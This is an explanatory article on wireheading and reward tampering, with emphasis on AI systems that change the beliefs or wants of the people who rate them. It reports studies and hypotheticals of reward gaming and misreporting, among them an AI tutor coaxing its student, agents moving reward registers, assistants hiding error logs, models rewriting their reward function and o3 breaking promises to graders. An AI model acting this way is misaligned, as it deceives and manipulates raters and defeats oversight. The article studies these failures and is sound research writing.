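# Changing the Human as Wireheading: How Far the Comparison with Sensor Tampering Holds

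## What are wireheading, sensor tampering and changing the human?

In AI research, wireheading means getting reward by acting on the mechanism that produces it, without doing what the designers meant the reward to encourage. It is like a student getting a better grade by breaking into the teacher's spreadsheet instead of studying. Researchers have mostly studied wireheading with sensors and computer code in mind. But many AI systems now learn from people's judgments, so the mechanism that produces their reward includes a person, who can also change. Someone who rates an AI's work may give it a better rating because the work improved, because the AI misled her, or because the AI changed what she wants from it. It is not obvious whether changing what she wants counts as wireheading.

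### Reward, policy and human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that a program, called the agent, receives after taking actions. A training procedure adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. During training, the agent tries different actions, and the procedure makes those that preceded high rewards more likely. The procedure uses only the reward, so it continues in the same way even if the reward stops tracking what the designers care about.

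In chess, the reward is easy to define as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for "be a helpful assistant", so designers ask people to rate the AI's answers or to say which of two answers is better. People give these judgments slowly, so designers often train a second program to predict them and use its predictions as the reward.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) splits this machinery into a reward function, which is the program that turns information into a number, and whatever gathers that information. There may also be a way for a user to correct the function later. "Reward channel" is a convenient name for everything between the state of the world and the number, including the sensors, the code and the human raters.

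### The rats

The idea of wireheading goes back to an experiment on rats. James Olds was giving a rat brief electric shocks to the brain in an open field when he noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had received the last one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner then tested the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). The neuroscience blog NeuWrite West describes the design in *Olds & Milner, 1954*. Each rat sat in a box with a lever. For three hours, every press sent current through an electrode in the rat's brain; for another thirty minutes, the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner compared how much of the time the rat spent pressing in each period. At some sites in the brain, rats pressed far more with the current on. At others they avoided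 it, and at many it made no difference. When the electrode was in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, Olds and Milner called the control over the animal "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward".

Four years later, Olds (1958) reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that when the pedal delivered no current, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, more or less by accident, and then five times an hour or less. With current at the best sites, they pressed it several thousand times an hour. Olds also made rats cross a painful electrified grid to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for the brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

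In the popular version, as told in AISafety.info's introductory explainer *what is wireheading*, some of the rats press until they die of hunger or thirst. Olds published a less extreme 48-hour record of one rat, which pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down considerably when they had the pedal all day. The claim that rats will choose the current over food and water is better supported, and the review *Dopamine and Beyond* treats it as established.

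It is less clear whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation. Researchers at first thought it caused pleasure, but *Seeking motivation and reward* describes later observations that it makes animals walk and sniff about and work harder for other rewards, which looks more like seeking than bliss. This hardly matters for the comparison with AI, because either way the lever produces a brain signal that food normally produces, without the food.

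### The delusion box

The computer scientists Ring and Orseau turned this into a thought experiment about machines in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agents are variations on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner that considers every environment a computer program could produce and picks the action with the best expected result. No real computer could run AIXI. Each agent takes actions and receives observations, and a utility function assigns a value to what it has seen so far.

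Ring and Orseau put a device called a delusion box between the agent and the world. Observations pass through the box before they reach the agent, and the agent writes the program that the box runs. At first the box passes everything along unchanged, and the agent can leave it that way or have it output anything else.

They then ask which of four kinds of agent would use it.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. It sets the box to output 1 forever. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box being there, and *r* the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once *P* exceeds 1 / (2 − *r*). An agent that expects 0.5 without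 the box will switch by the time *P* passes two thirds, and one that expects 0.9 will switch by about 91 percent. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to raise *P* as high as necessary.

A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It uses the box to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. The agent can prefer the box even when the box is unlikely to work. If the box can fake success in three steps and the real route takes ten, the box needs only a better than 1 in 128 chance of working.

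A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each correct guess about its next observation. The world is hard to predict, so the agent uses the box to give itself monotonous observations, which are easy to guess.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception, because its utility grows as it rules out possible environments, and it learns nothing about the world from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent will not consistently use the box.

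Of the three agents that use the delusion box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they blind themselves. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite its reward, a single number, and can go on observing everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user, except that it can still think clearly. In the second half of the paper, they let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. Under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact, because it already has maximum reward and only has to avoid losing it.

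Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Hibbard still regards the box as in a sense a formal version of what the rats did. The reinforcement-learning case is simple enough to check by hand, since it requires only an input that determines the agent's utility and a way for the agent to write that input.

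### Observed reward and intended reward

The delusion box makes the observed reward differ from the intended reward. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, and the intended reward is the number it would receive if the reward channel worked as its designers meant. The observed reward can be written as *f*(*o*), where *o* is the information that arrives and *f* is the reward function that scores it. Interference can therefore target either *o* or *f*.

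Sensor tampering changes *o*. Everitt and colleagues, who call it input tampering, give the example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The reward code is unchanged, but it is scoring a false position.

Reward function tampering changes *f*. In another of their examples, an agent receives software updates from its manufacturer over a wireless link. It works out how to write its own update, which replaces its scoring code with a version that always awards the maximum. The score is then the same whether or not the information going into it is accurate.

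Everitt and colleagues also count interference with the feedback that trains *f* as reward function tampering. They illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially favors rocks and gets fixed only if the agent passes the square where the user stands. Two other squares hold the settings for how much each object is worth. An agent that maximizes observed reward avoids the user's square, changes the settings so that both objects count as valuable, and collects everything.

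All these agents are hypothetical or very simple, but researchers have also measured the gap in trained systems. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had small language models write one-sentence summaries of news articles and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, one model's reward climbed to about 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. With outside grading, quality was about 0.20. The reward channel in this experiment is very short, because the model grades itself.

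Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied something closer to sensor tampering. An agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it got reward for relieving artificial "needs" that build up over time, such as the need to see something new. Metoyer then added an action that sets all the needs to zero. Of 80 training runs, 71 learned the puzzle without that action and 2 learned it with the action available. By Metoyer's calculation, resetting the needs can bring only a limited amount of reward, and the best policy would use the reset once or twice and then solve the puzzle. Metoyer's agents got stuck on the reset even though it wasn't their best option, whereas Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box because it is.

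An agent can get unearned reward without interfering with the channel. In the video game CoastRunners, an AI steering a boat learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. The score counter worked as built, but the designers had chosen a poor thing to count. Researchers call all ways of getting unearned reward "reward hacking", and Africa and Ting treat wireheading as the kind in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself.

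The boundary of wireheading is blurry and depends on what the designers wanted. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, imagines an AI whose only reward comes from a human tester pressing a button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the researchers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away, the same software is doing what it was designed to do.

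Armstrong's follow-up, *Defining AI wireheading*, proposes that an agent wireheads if, instead of moving toward its goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that is supposed to measure the goal, so that the channel stops measuring it. An AI tasked with raising air pressure is wireheading if it seizes the world's barometers or builds a pressurized dome around each one. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is a disaster but not wireheading, because the air pressure really did go up. Armstrong admits that the domes could grow and merge until they cover the planet, with no sharp line along the way. Armstrong's list of clear cases also includes an AI that threatens the humans who decide its reward.

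### Two uses of the word

In the button and threat cases, the AI wireheads *itself* by using a person as part of its reward channel. The AI's reward goes up whether or not the person feels good, since a rater who types "excellent" out of fear raises it as much as a delighted one does.

People also say that an AI might wirehead *a person*, using the word in a different, older sense. The AI Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* entry defines it as artificial stimulation of the brain to experience pleasure, and a commenter under Armstrong's essay traces the term to the writer Larry Niven, around 1970. In the standard thought experiment, given by AISafety.info, a powerful AI has the goal "make humans happy" and pumps everyone full of heroin. Here the person is in the position of the rat, and the AI attaches the wires. The AI's own reward channel may be working correctly. If its reward function scores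 pleasure and people do feel pleasure, the problem is that somebody gave the AI a bad goal, since it has tampered with nothing on its own side.

One act can fit both descriptions. An AI that earns reward from a person's ratings could drug her so that she rates everything highly. But an act can also fit only one of them. The comparison with sensor tampering concerns the AI's reward, regardless of what the person feels.

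### Ana and her tutor

Suppose Ana wants to hold conversations in Spanish, so she signs up with an AI language tutor and rates each lesson from one to five stars. The service stores her ratings, and their average is the tutor's reward. The tutor's designers assumed that Ana would be pleased when her Spanish improved. The tutor can raise the average in at least four ways.

It can teach her well. It makes her speak from the first week, corrects her, and picks topics slightly above her level. Some of the lessons are uncomfortable. After some months she can follow a conversation and take part in it, and she gives the lessons five stars.

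The tutor can forge the stored ratings, for example by changing Ana's three stars to five. This doesn't change her Spanish, her opinion that the lessons are mediocre, or what she wants.

It can also convince Ana that she is fluent when she isn't, by talking to her slowly in phrases she has already memorized and setting her tests that anyone would pass. She still wants to hold conversations, believes she now can, and gives five stars in good faith.

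Finally, it can lead Ana to want only pleasant, easy drills. It makes the drills fun and conversation practice tedious, and it sometimes tells her that plenty of people enjoy a language without speaking it. She gradually stops caring about conversation.

"Changing the human" covers what the tutor does to Ana's beliefs and wants. It would also cover nagging her into ratings she doesn't mean, but for the drills, she means the ratings she gives. She knows she couldn't order a coffee in Madrid, and it doesn't bother her. If a friend asks, she says the tutor gives her exactly what she wants.

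## Why would an AI have a reason to change the person who rates it?

The tutor that led Ana to prefer easy drills raised its reward without forging a rating or telling her anything false about her Spanish. If only the rating counts, Ana is just one part of the process that turns a lesson into a number. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a proposal for training AI systems on learned models of human judgment, lists human feedback among the parts of the reward process that an agent might interfere with, along with the observations that the reward program scores, the program's code, and the machine register that holds the result.

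*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that something physical has to compute every reward, even one as abstract as the score in a board game, and an agent that can act broadly enough in the world can tamper with it. The paper calls this particularly concerning when a human is part of the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to "coerce or harm them in order to get reward". The same incentive applies to milder methods, such as flattery and persuasion, if they raise the rating.

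### The path test

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned this reasoning into a test. They draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, another is the score it maximizes, and the rest are things in the world. The test determines whether the agent could have a reason to control a given one of those things as a means to a higher score. They call such a reason an instrumental control incentive.

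Under this definition, the incentive exists if the agent's control over *X* matters to its score. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, but *X* takes the value it would have had under some other action, while the chosen action's other effects stay the same. If this changes the expected score for every optimal policy, the agent has the incentive.

Checking this directly would require knowing all the probabilities, but the theorem in *Agent Incentives* requires only the arrows. A diagram allows an incentive to control *X*, meaning that at least one choice of probabilities creates it, if and only if some path of arrows runs from the decision, through *X*, to the score.

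Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that picks posts for a user and maximizes clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The program would gain from controlling the user's opinions both before and after she sees the posts, but it can only influence the later ones, so only those pass the test. They point out that it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so the program could do better by stirring up strong emotions first. They also apply the test to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI would try to manipulate its human overseer. The AI's decision affects its reward through the overseer's behavior, just as the posts affect clicks through the user's opinions.

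### Rocks, diamonds and raters

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply the path test to an agent whose reward function can change. The observed reward is *R*(*s*, θ), where *s* is the state of the world and the parameters θ set how much each feature of the world counts toward the reward. Designers usually treat θ as constant, but here its next value depends on its current value, on corrections from the user, and on what the agent does. The intended reward is *R*(*s*, θ′), where θ′ is the set of parameters the designers intended.

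The agent can now affect its reward by changing either the state of the world or θ. The designers want it to do so only by changing the state of the world, because the user benefits from that state and rarely from the value of θ.

The grid of rocks and diamonds is the smallest example of this. Each kind of object has a parameter of +1 or −1, and the reward at each step is the diamond parameter times the number of diamonds in the goal area, plus the rock parameter times the number of rocks there. With one diamond and one rock, an agent that accepts the user's correction can get at most 1 per step, by leaving the rock outside. An agent that tampers so that both parameters are +1 gets 2 per step for bringing in both objects, although the intended parameters would give 1 − 1 = 0.

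An observer who saw only the grid and the agent's moves could not tell that this was tampering. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as violating conditions that the designers assume will hold. In this example, the designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the parameter squares. Someone has to specify that those squares are the reward function and the rest of the grid is the world.

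Ana can take the place of the parameters. The state is the lesson she has just had, and θ is how much she cares about conversation, comfort, and anything else that affects her rating. θ′ is what she cared about when she signed up. The tutor's actions can change θ, and θ affects the rating, so the path exists and the diagram has the same shape as the grid's.

In the grid, though, the user and the parameters occupy different squares, so someone outside the parameters knows that the goal is diamonds. The swap removes that separation, because Ana is both the user and the parameters. Whoever draws the diagram decides to label her earlier wants θ′, and the diagram can't show whether those wants deserve the label.

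### Ten sessions with Ana

Suppose Ana now rates each session out of ten instead of giving stars, and the tutor maximizes the sum of her ratings. She gives good lessons a 6, since they are useful but somewhat uncomfortable. The tutor could instead spend two sessions coaxing her toward easy drills. She finds those two sessions pointless and rates each a 3, but after that she likes the drills and gives every session a 9.

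Over *n* sessions, teaching well earns 6*n*. Coaxing earns 3 + 3 + 9(*n* − 2), which is 9*n* − 12. This is larger than 6*n* when 3*n* is more than 12, so changing Ana earns more than teaching well if there are more than four sessions.

| Sessions | Teach well | Coax, then drill |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 30 | 33 |
| 10 | 60 | 78 |

The tutor doesn't need to be confident that the coaxing will work. Suppose that when it fails, Ana goes back to good lessons and rates them 6 as before. Over ten sessions, the tutor loses 6 points if the attempt fails and gains 18 if it succeeds, so coaxing gives a higher expected total rating whenever its chance of success is above one in four.

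The table also shows a limit of the path test. The diagrams for a three-session course and a ten-session course have the same arrows, including the path through Ana's wants, yet the best policy over three sessions is to teach her Spanish. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can never establish that there is one. If Ana rated every lesson 10 no matter what, the path would still be in the diagram, but the tutor would gain nothing from it. The arrows also can't show how strong one incentive is compared with another, so they can't settle whether a real tutor would do better by teaching or by coaxing. That takes numbers like the ones above, which are hard to get for actual people.

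An AI can have an incentive to change the person who rates it without intending to do so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would benefit from control over something, from intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy. An AI can also change people without either. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that a system whose reward matched a person's true utility would still change her preferences through its recommendations, without hacking or coercion. The path test would miss such a change if it were only a side effect, because the test looks for changes that serve as a means to reward.

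### Corrupt feedback

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) builds the possibility of interference into the definition of the learning problem. In its model, the agent acts and may also ask its supervisor a question. The supervisor's answer is the true feedback. A corruption function may alter this answer, depending on the state of the world, before the agent receives it as the observed feedback. The agent learns from the observed feedback, while the researchers judge the agent by a true reward that it never sees.

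In the paper's running example, an automated personal assistant learns from its user's satisfaction. The true reward is the user's satisfaction according to her "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation", and the corruption function is the difference between those preferences and the ones she reports.

To apply this to Ana, we can suppose that with her original preferences she would have rated the drills 3. Over ten sessions the coaxing tutor observes a total reward of 78, but its true reward is 30, because each of the ten sessions is worth 3 by those preferences. The other 48 points are corruption, six for each of the eight sessions of drills. If the true reward were instead Ana's satisfaction by whatever preferences she has at the time, those eight sessions would contain no corruption. The example therefore makes every manipulated preference corrupt by definition. It sets up the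 problem clearly, but it can't be used as evidence that changing Ana's wants is tampering, because that is one of its assumptions.

Kumar and colleagues argue that changing a person's preferences is equivalent to corrupting their feedback if the agent observes the same feedback either way. The first changes the function that produces the feedback once, and the second changes the function's output at every step. They are right as far as the agent's reward goes. A tutor that changes Ana's 3s to 9s in the database for eight sessions receives the same numbers as a tutor that gets her to mean the 9s.

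The REALab software simulates a 3D world in which feedback is physical and the reward signal is unprotected. Each feedback "register" consists of two blocks, and the agent reads the distance between them along one axis as a number. Pushing one block distorts only the current reading, which the next update corrects, while pushing the other distorts every later reading as well. The first is like badgering a person into one good rating, and the second is like permanently changing her preferences.

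The researchers tested three kinds of agent on an apple-collecting task. An agent trained on ordinary reward ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks that served as registers, carrying them off because moving a block gave far more reward than collecting an apple. An agent that imitated a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice on the value of each action and maximized that advice one step at a time. It also mostly collected apples, but it picked up a block when collecting an apple brought it right next to one.

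Blocks are a very crude stand-in for a person. The experiment shows that reward-trained agents will tamper when tampering is easy and earns a high reward, which supports half of the case about Ana. The other half, that people are as easy to influence as blocks are to move, needs evidence about people. The agents also had to discover by chance that they could move the blocks. When the researchers placed the blocks too far away, the agents didn't explore enough to find this out, and the researchers had to adjust the distance.

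An AI often can't do its task without affecting the person who rates it. A robot that stacks boxes could in principle do its whole job without affecting its supervisor, but an AI tutor can't teach a student who rates it without talking to her. Kumar and colleagues make this point about tasks that require conversation with the supervisor. They add that an assistant has to predict how its user will react to be useful, and can use the same predictions to influence her. This may be the best reason to think of the human as a weak part of the reward channel. Engineers can isolate a sensor to protect it from tampering, but isolating the student from the tutor would make the tutor useless.

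### The user inside the formula

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *User manipulation* that an AI with any goal that involves dealing with its users or programmers will by default have an incentive to "optimize" those people along the way. He means this to apply to systems that follow instructions as well as systems that collect scores.

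Arbital's *User maximization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, considers an AI that picks the policy most likely to carry out its user's instructions. If the AI treats the instructions as a variable its policy can affect, rather than as a constant, it can raise its chance of success by getting the user to ask for something easier, as well as by getting better at the task. Suppose the tutor has a 60 percent chance of success when Ana asks to become conversational and a 99 percent chance when she asks for a pleasant half hour. A tutor that maximizes its chance of doing whatever she asks has a reason to steer her toward the second request, even if nobody rates anything.

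In both entries, the AI has a reason to change the person unless designers prevent it. One obvious approach is to move the person's wants out of the formula, but this is harder than it sounds because the AI still has to find out what the person wants.

### Does a trained model pursue reward?

So far the argument has been about the best policy for a given reward. Training produces some policy that did well, but that policy may not aim at reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it usually won't.

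Turner considers a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, and those are mostly about trash. One day the robot works out that it could press the button itself. Thoughts about pressing the button have never been rewarded, so they have little influence on its decisions. And if the robot has come to care about putting trash away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of putting trash away. Turner grants that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with reward, such as caring about trash. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes without making that their main aim.

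By the same reasoning, a tutor that had come to care about Ana's Spanish would refuse to coax her, however many points it would earn. Turner's argument gives much less reassurance about coaxing that the tutor has already practiced. If the tutor sometimes drifted into easy drills during training, and the training procedure credited those early sessions with the 9s that came later, it would strengthen the habit whether or not the tutor had any notion of reward. The dispute therefore matters most for ways of changing the rater that training never reinforced, because a model that pursues reward could think of one, while a model that doesn't would have no particular reason to look.

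Turner's original argument was about a particular family of training methods and mostly did not address language models. Critics think it covers too little. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a forum request for proofs or experiments, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Language models often cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing in the answers that a test expects. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner counts this as finding an unintended solution rather than pursuing the reward signal itself. When the AI company Anthropic ran an experiment that nudged its model Claude toward rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely,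 partly because language models already know what reward is when reward-based training begins, so the training can reinforce thoughts about reward. One reader replied that OpenAI's model o3 seems to want to "solve the task", and that its idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people meant. If so, o3 could cause much of the same trouble without being a pure reward-seeker.

The best measurements so far come from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), notes that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, so asking it about its motives isn't reliable. The researchers instead changed those beliefs by training two copies of a model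 on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders prefer one style of code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then favors the style its own documents say graders prefer, the size of the gap between the copies shows how strongly the model's behavior depends on what the grader rewards.

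The researchers tested successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training, and the gap in favor of the grader tended to grow as training went on. The gap between two other authorities stayed small. A late version was also much more willing to break a promise to its supervisor if it believed that graders reward finishing the task at any cost. As a check, the researchers measured a model that another group had deliberately trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

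These results make it hard to argue that trained models are indifferent to reward, at least before safety training, but they don't show why the models care about it. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether a model wants a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from January 2026, argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as wanting reward. It describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward in the current episode, meaning the stretch of activity over which training adds up the score. A tutor like that would coax Ana if all ten sessions were one episode, but if each session were its own episode, it would never accept a 3 today to get a 9 next week.

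Pleasing a grader is also different from changing one. The o3 versions adapted their code to preferences that the invented documents had already fixed, and nothing they wrote could change those preferences. Ana's tutor, however, can change its grader's preferences in every lesson.

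## Does it matter whether the AI changes what a person says, believes or wants?

A person who rates an AI's work does roughly the job of a reward program. She takes in information about the work, judges it by what she wants, and gives a rating. An AI can raise the rating by interfering with any of these steps, and its reward goes up by the same amount whichever step it chooses. But the choice matters a lot to the person, mainly because it determines who could still discover that something went wrong.

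| Change | Similar tampering | What the AI alters | What still records the truth | Would she retract her rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report change (bribes, pressure, some flattery) | Forging a reading | What she says | Her own opinion | Yes, once she can speak freely |
| Belief change | Sensor tampering | What she thinks happened | The outside world, and her own unchanged wants | Yes, once she learns the facts |
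| Want change | Rewriting the reward function | What she counts as good | Old records and other people's memories | Perhaps not, even if she learns everything |

### What each change leaves intact

Suppose Ana's AI tutor offers her a free month for a five-star rating. She takes the offer but still thinks the lesson was mediocre. Her rating is as false as a forged one, even though she typed it herself, but anyone can learn her real opinion by asking her in private. Flattery is harder to classify because it could change her report, if she adds a star out of politeness, or her beliefs, if she comes to think the lessons are better than they are.

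Changing a person's beliefs resembles sensor tampering. In one gridworld example, Everitt and colleagues reward an agent for the diamonds its camera detects, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. A tutor that makes Ana wrongly think she is fluent does something similar, but it deceives her rather than itself.

Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has more reason to tamper when the false observations reach only the reward function. The tutor can keep a perfect list of Ana's mistakes while telling her she hardly makes any, so it doesn't have to blind itself as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does.

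Ana's actual Spanish still shows the truth, and in a sense so do her wants. When she meets a Spanish speaker and can't understand a word, she withdraws her five-star rating. Nobody has to persuade her that conversation matters, because she never stopped wanting it.

If the tutor has changed what she wants, she can meet the same Spanish speaker, understand just as little, and still stand by her rating. If a friend showed her how the tutor coaxed her toward drills, she might be angry, since people can care about how they came to want something, or she might not mind and book another drill. If she doesn't mind, the evidence of what she used to want is outside her, for example in her sign-up form. Whether that form should still count is a moral question that the comparison with tampering doesn't settle.

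Everitt and colleagues point out another difference between the two kinds of tampering. Engineers can run a reward program on any input they like, but they can't easily do the same with the process that turns the state of the world into that input. This suggests a practical check, which is to ask Ana to rate an imaginary course that leaves her good at drills but unable to order a coffee. Suppose she would have given it two stars when she signed up. If she falsely believes she is fluent, she still gives it two, because she doesn't realize it describes her own course. If she has come to love drills, she gives it five. The check requires an answer from before the tutor started, and it assumes she can judge an imaginary course as she would a real one.

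### Is the person part of the reward function?

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object to treating a changed user as a changed reward function. They study programs that recommend news and posts, where the reward is a fixed formula applied to clicks or likes. Changing the user does not change that formula. The user is part of the environment, and her interests help determine what happens after each recommendation. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore classify changing her as "transition tampering", meaning interference with how the environment moves from one state to the next. They add that in reward function tampering, the agent's actions do not change the intended parameters, whereas recommendations do change a user's interests.

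Their description also fits Ana's tutor, since its reward is a fixed average of stored stars. But as in the grid of rocks and diamonds, what counts as the reward function depends on what people treat as one. The tutor's designers left it to Ana to judge what makes a lesson good, so her judgment could count as part of the reward function. The case is weaker for clicks, because people click for many reasons besides approval. The label matters in practice because Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that several remedies for reward function tampering fail when the user is part of the environment.

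The table describes what happens inside the person, but the classification can change depending on how the person's feedback is then used. If the service trains a reward model on Ana's star ratings, a bribe, a false belief and a new want all corrupt the model's training data, so all three become reward function tampering.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The mathematics is most developed for changes in belief. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who don't see everything an AI did. The rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard training on human feedback treats her preferences as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each course of events always produces the same observations, such training favors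 the policy that looks best to the rater.

They measure overestimation error, which is how much better something looks than it is, and underestimation error, which is how much worse it looks than it is. They then compare the policy that training favors with the policy that is really best.

- Deceptive inflation means that the trained policy looks better than the best one and has a higher average overestimation error.
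- Overjustification means that the trained policy is worse than the best one and has a lower average underestimation error. The AI has paid too high a price to make its good work visible.

Suppose a month of good teaching is worth 6 to Ana, but progress is hard to notice, so to her it looks like 5. A month of tests that anyone would pass is worth 3 and looks like 8. If the tutor is trained on how the month looks to Ana, training selects the easy tests, and her overestimation rises from 0 to 5, which is deceptive inflation. Now suppose the tutor can't give easy tests but can spend part of each lesson showing her charts of her progress. The month is then worth 5.5, because she practices less, and it also looks like 5.5. Training selects the charts, because good teaching without them looks like only 5. Ana now judges the tutor accurately but learns less Spanish than she would have without the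 charts, which is overjustification.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem is that training produces at least one of these failures if the policy that looks best isn't the best and the best policy doesn't look best. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. That requires more overestimation or less underestimation than under the best policy.

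A more suspicious rater doesn't necessarily help. In one example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log, from which the assistant can remove error messages. If she rarely suspects this, training teaches the assistant to hide its failures. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant prints a long report, which she dislikes reading. If she thinks no message means the assistant skipped the job, training teaches it to print the report every time. When Lang and colleagues simulated both examples, the AI's behavior switched at the levels of trust their theory predicted, except in four settings of the second example.

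The 2026 paper *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* builds on this result for AI agents whose evaluators don't have time to check everything the agents did.

### A mistaken rating can still reveal what she wants

If researchers know what a rater believed, they can learn from her mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters watched a video in which the hand was only in front of the ball, thought it had grasped the ball, and approved. If researchers took that approval at face value, they would reward the hand for hovering in front of the ball. If they know the raters thought they saw a grasp, they can conclude that the raters value grasping, and reward that instead.

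Lang and colleagues tried this kind of correction in four simulated settings. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training with the correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three settings, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail even with unlimited data. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing error messages, so the rater's choices show only an average of how much she values those two outcomes. An AI could wrongly infer that she likes suppressed errors.

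This method would make Ana's five stars for false fluency useful again. A service that knew what she believed could read them as approval of fluency and train the tutor to produce real fluency. That works because her wants haven't changed. Lang and colleagues assume a rater whose reward function is fixed, so their model leaves out changes in wants. If Ana had instead come to love drills, a service applying the same correction would find her beliefs accurate and conclude that she values drills.

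An AI can also limit what a person sees without deceiving her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant that shares a person's goals must sometimes reduce the information she receives. One reason is that some people make worse choices when they have all the details. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can account for what it leaves out. She becomes less certain, but her beliefs remain calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. A tutor that openly leaves out irregular verbs for the first month does something similar.

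### Why a rating doesn't show which change occurred

In practice, training doesn't separate beliefs from wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her at that moment. This reward function depends on her "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs, emotions and hunger. A method that assumes people choose well, apart from random slips, can infer that a bad chess player is trying to lose, or that people who click on clickbait want more of it.

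In one of their examples, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories until he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more of them. The model represents this as a single switch from one cognitive state to another, though we would naturally say that Bob acquired new beliefs about the world and that these changed what he wants to read.

Carroll and colleagues think that a change in someone's beliefs alone generally shouldn't count as a change in her reward function, but they argue that separating the two takes value judgments. Designers who model beliefs separately, for instance, still have to decide whether to evaluate the AI's actions by what the person believes or by what she would think if her beliefs were correct. Evaluating them by what she believes can give the AI a reason to deceive her.

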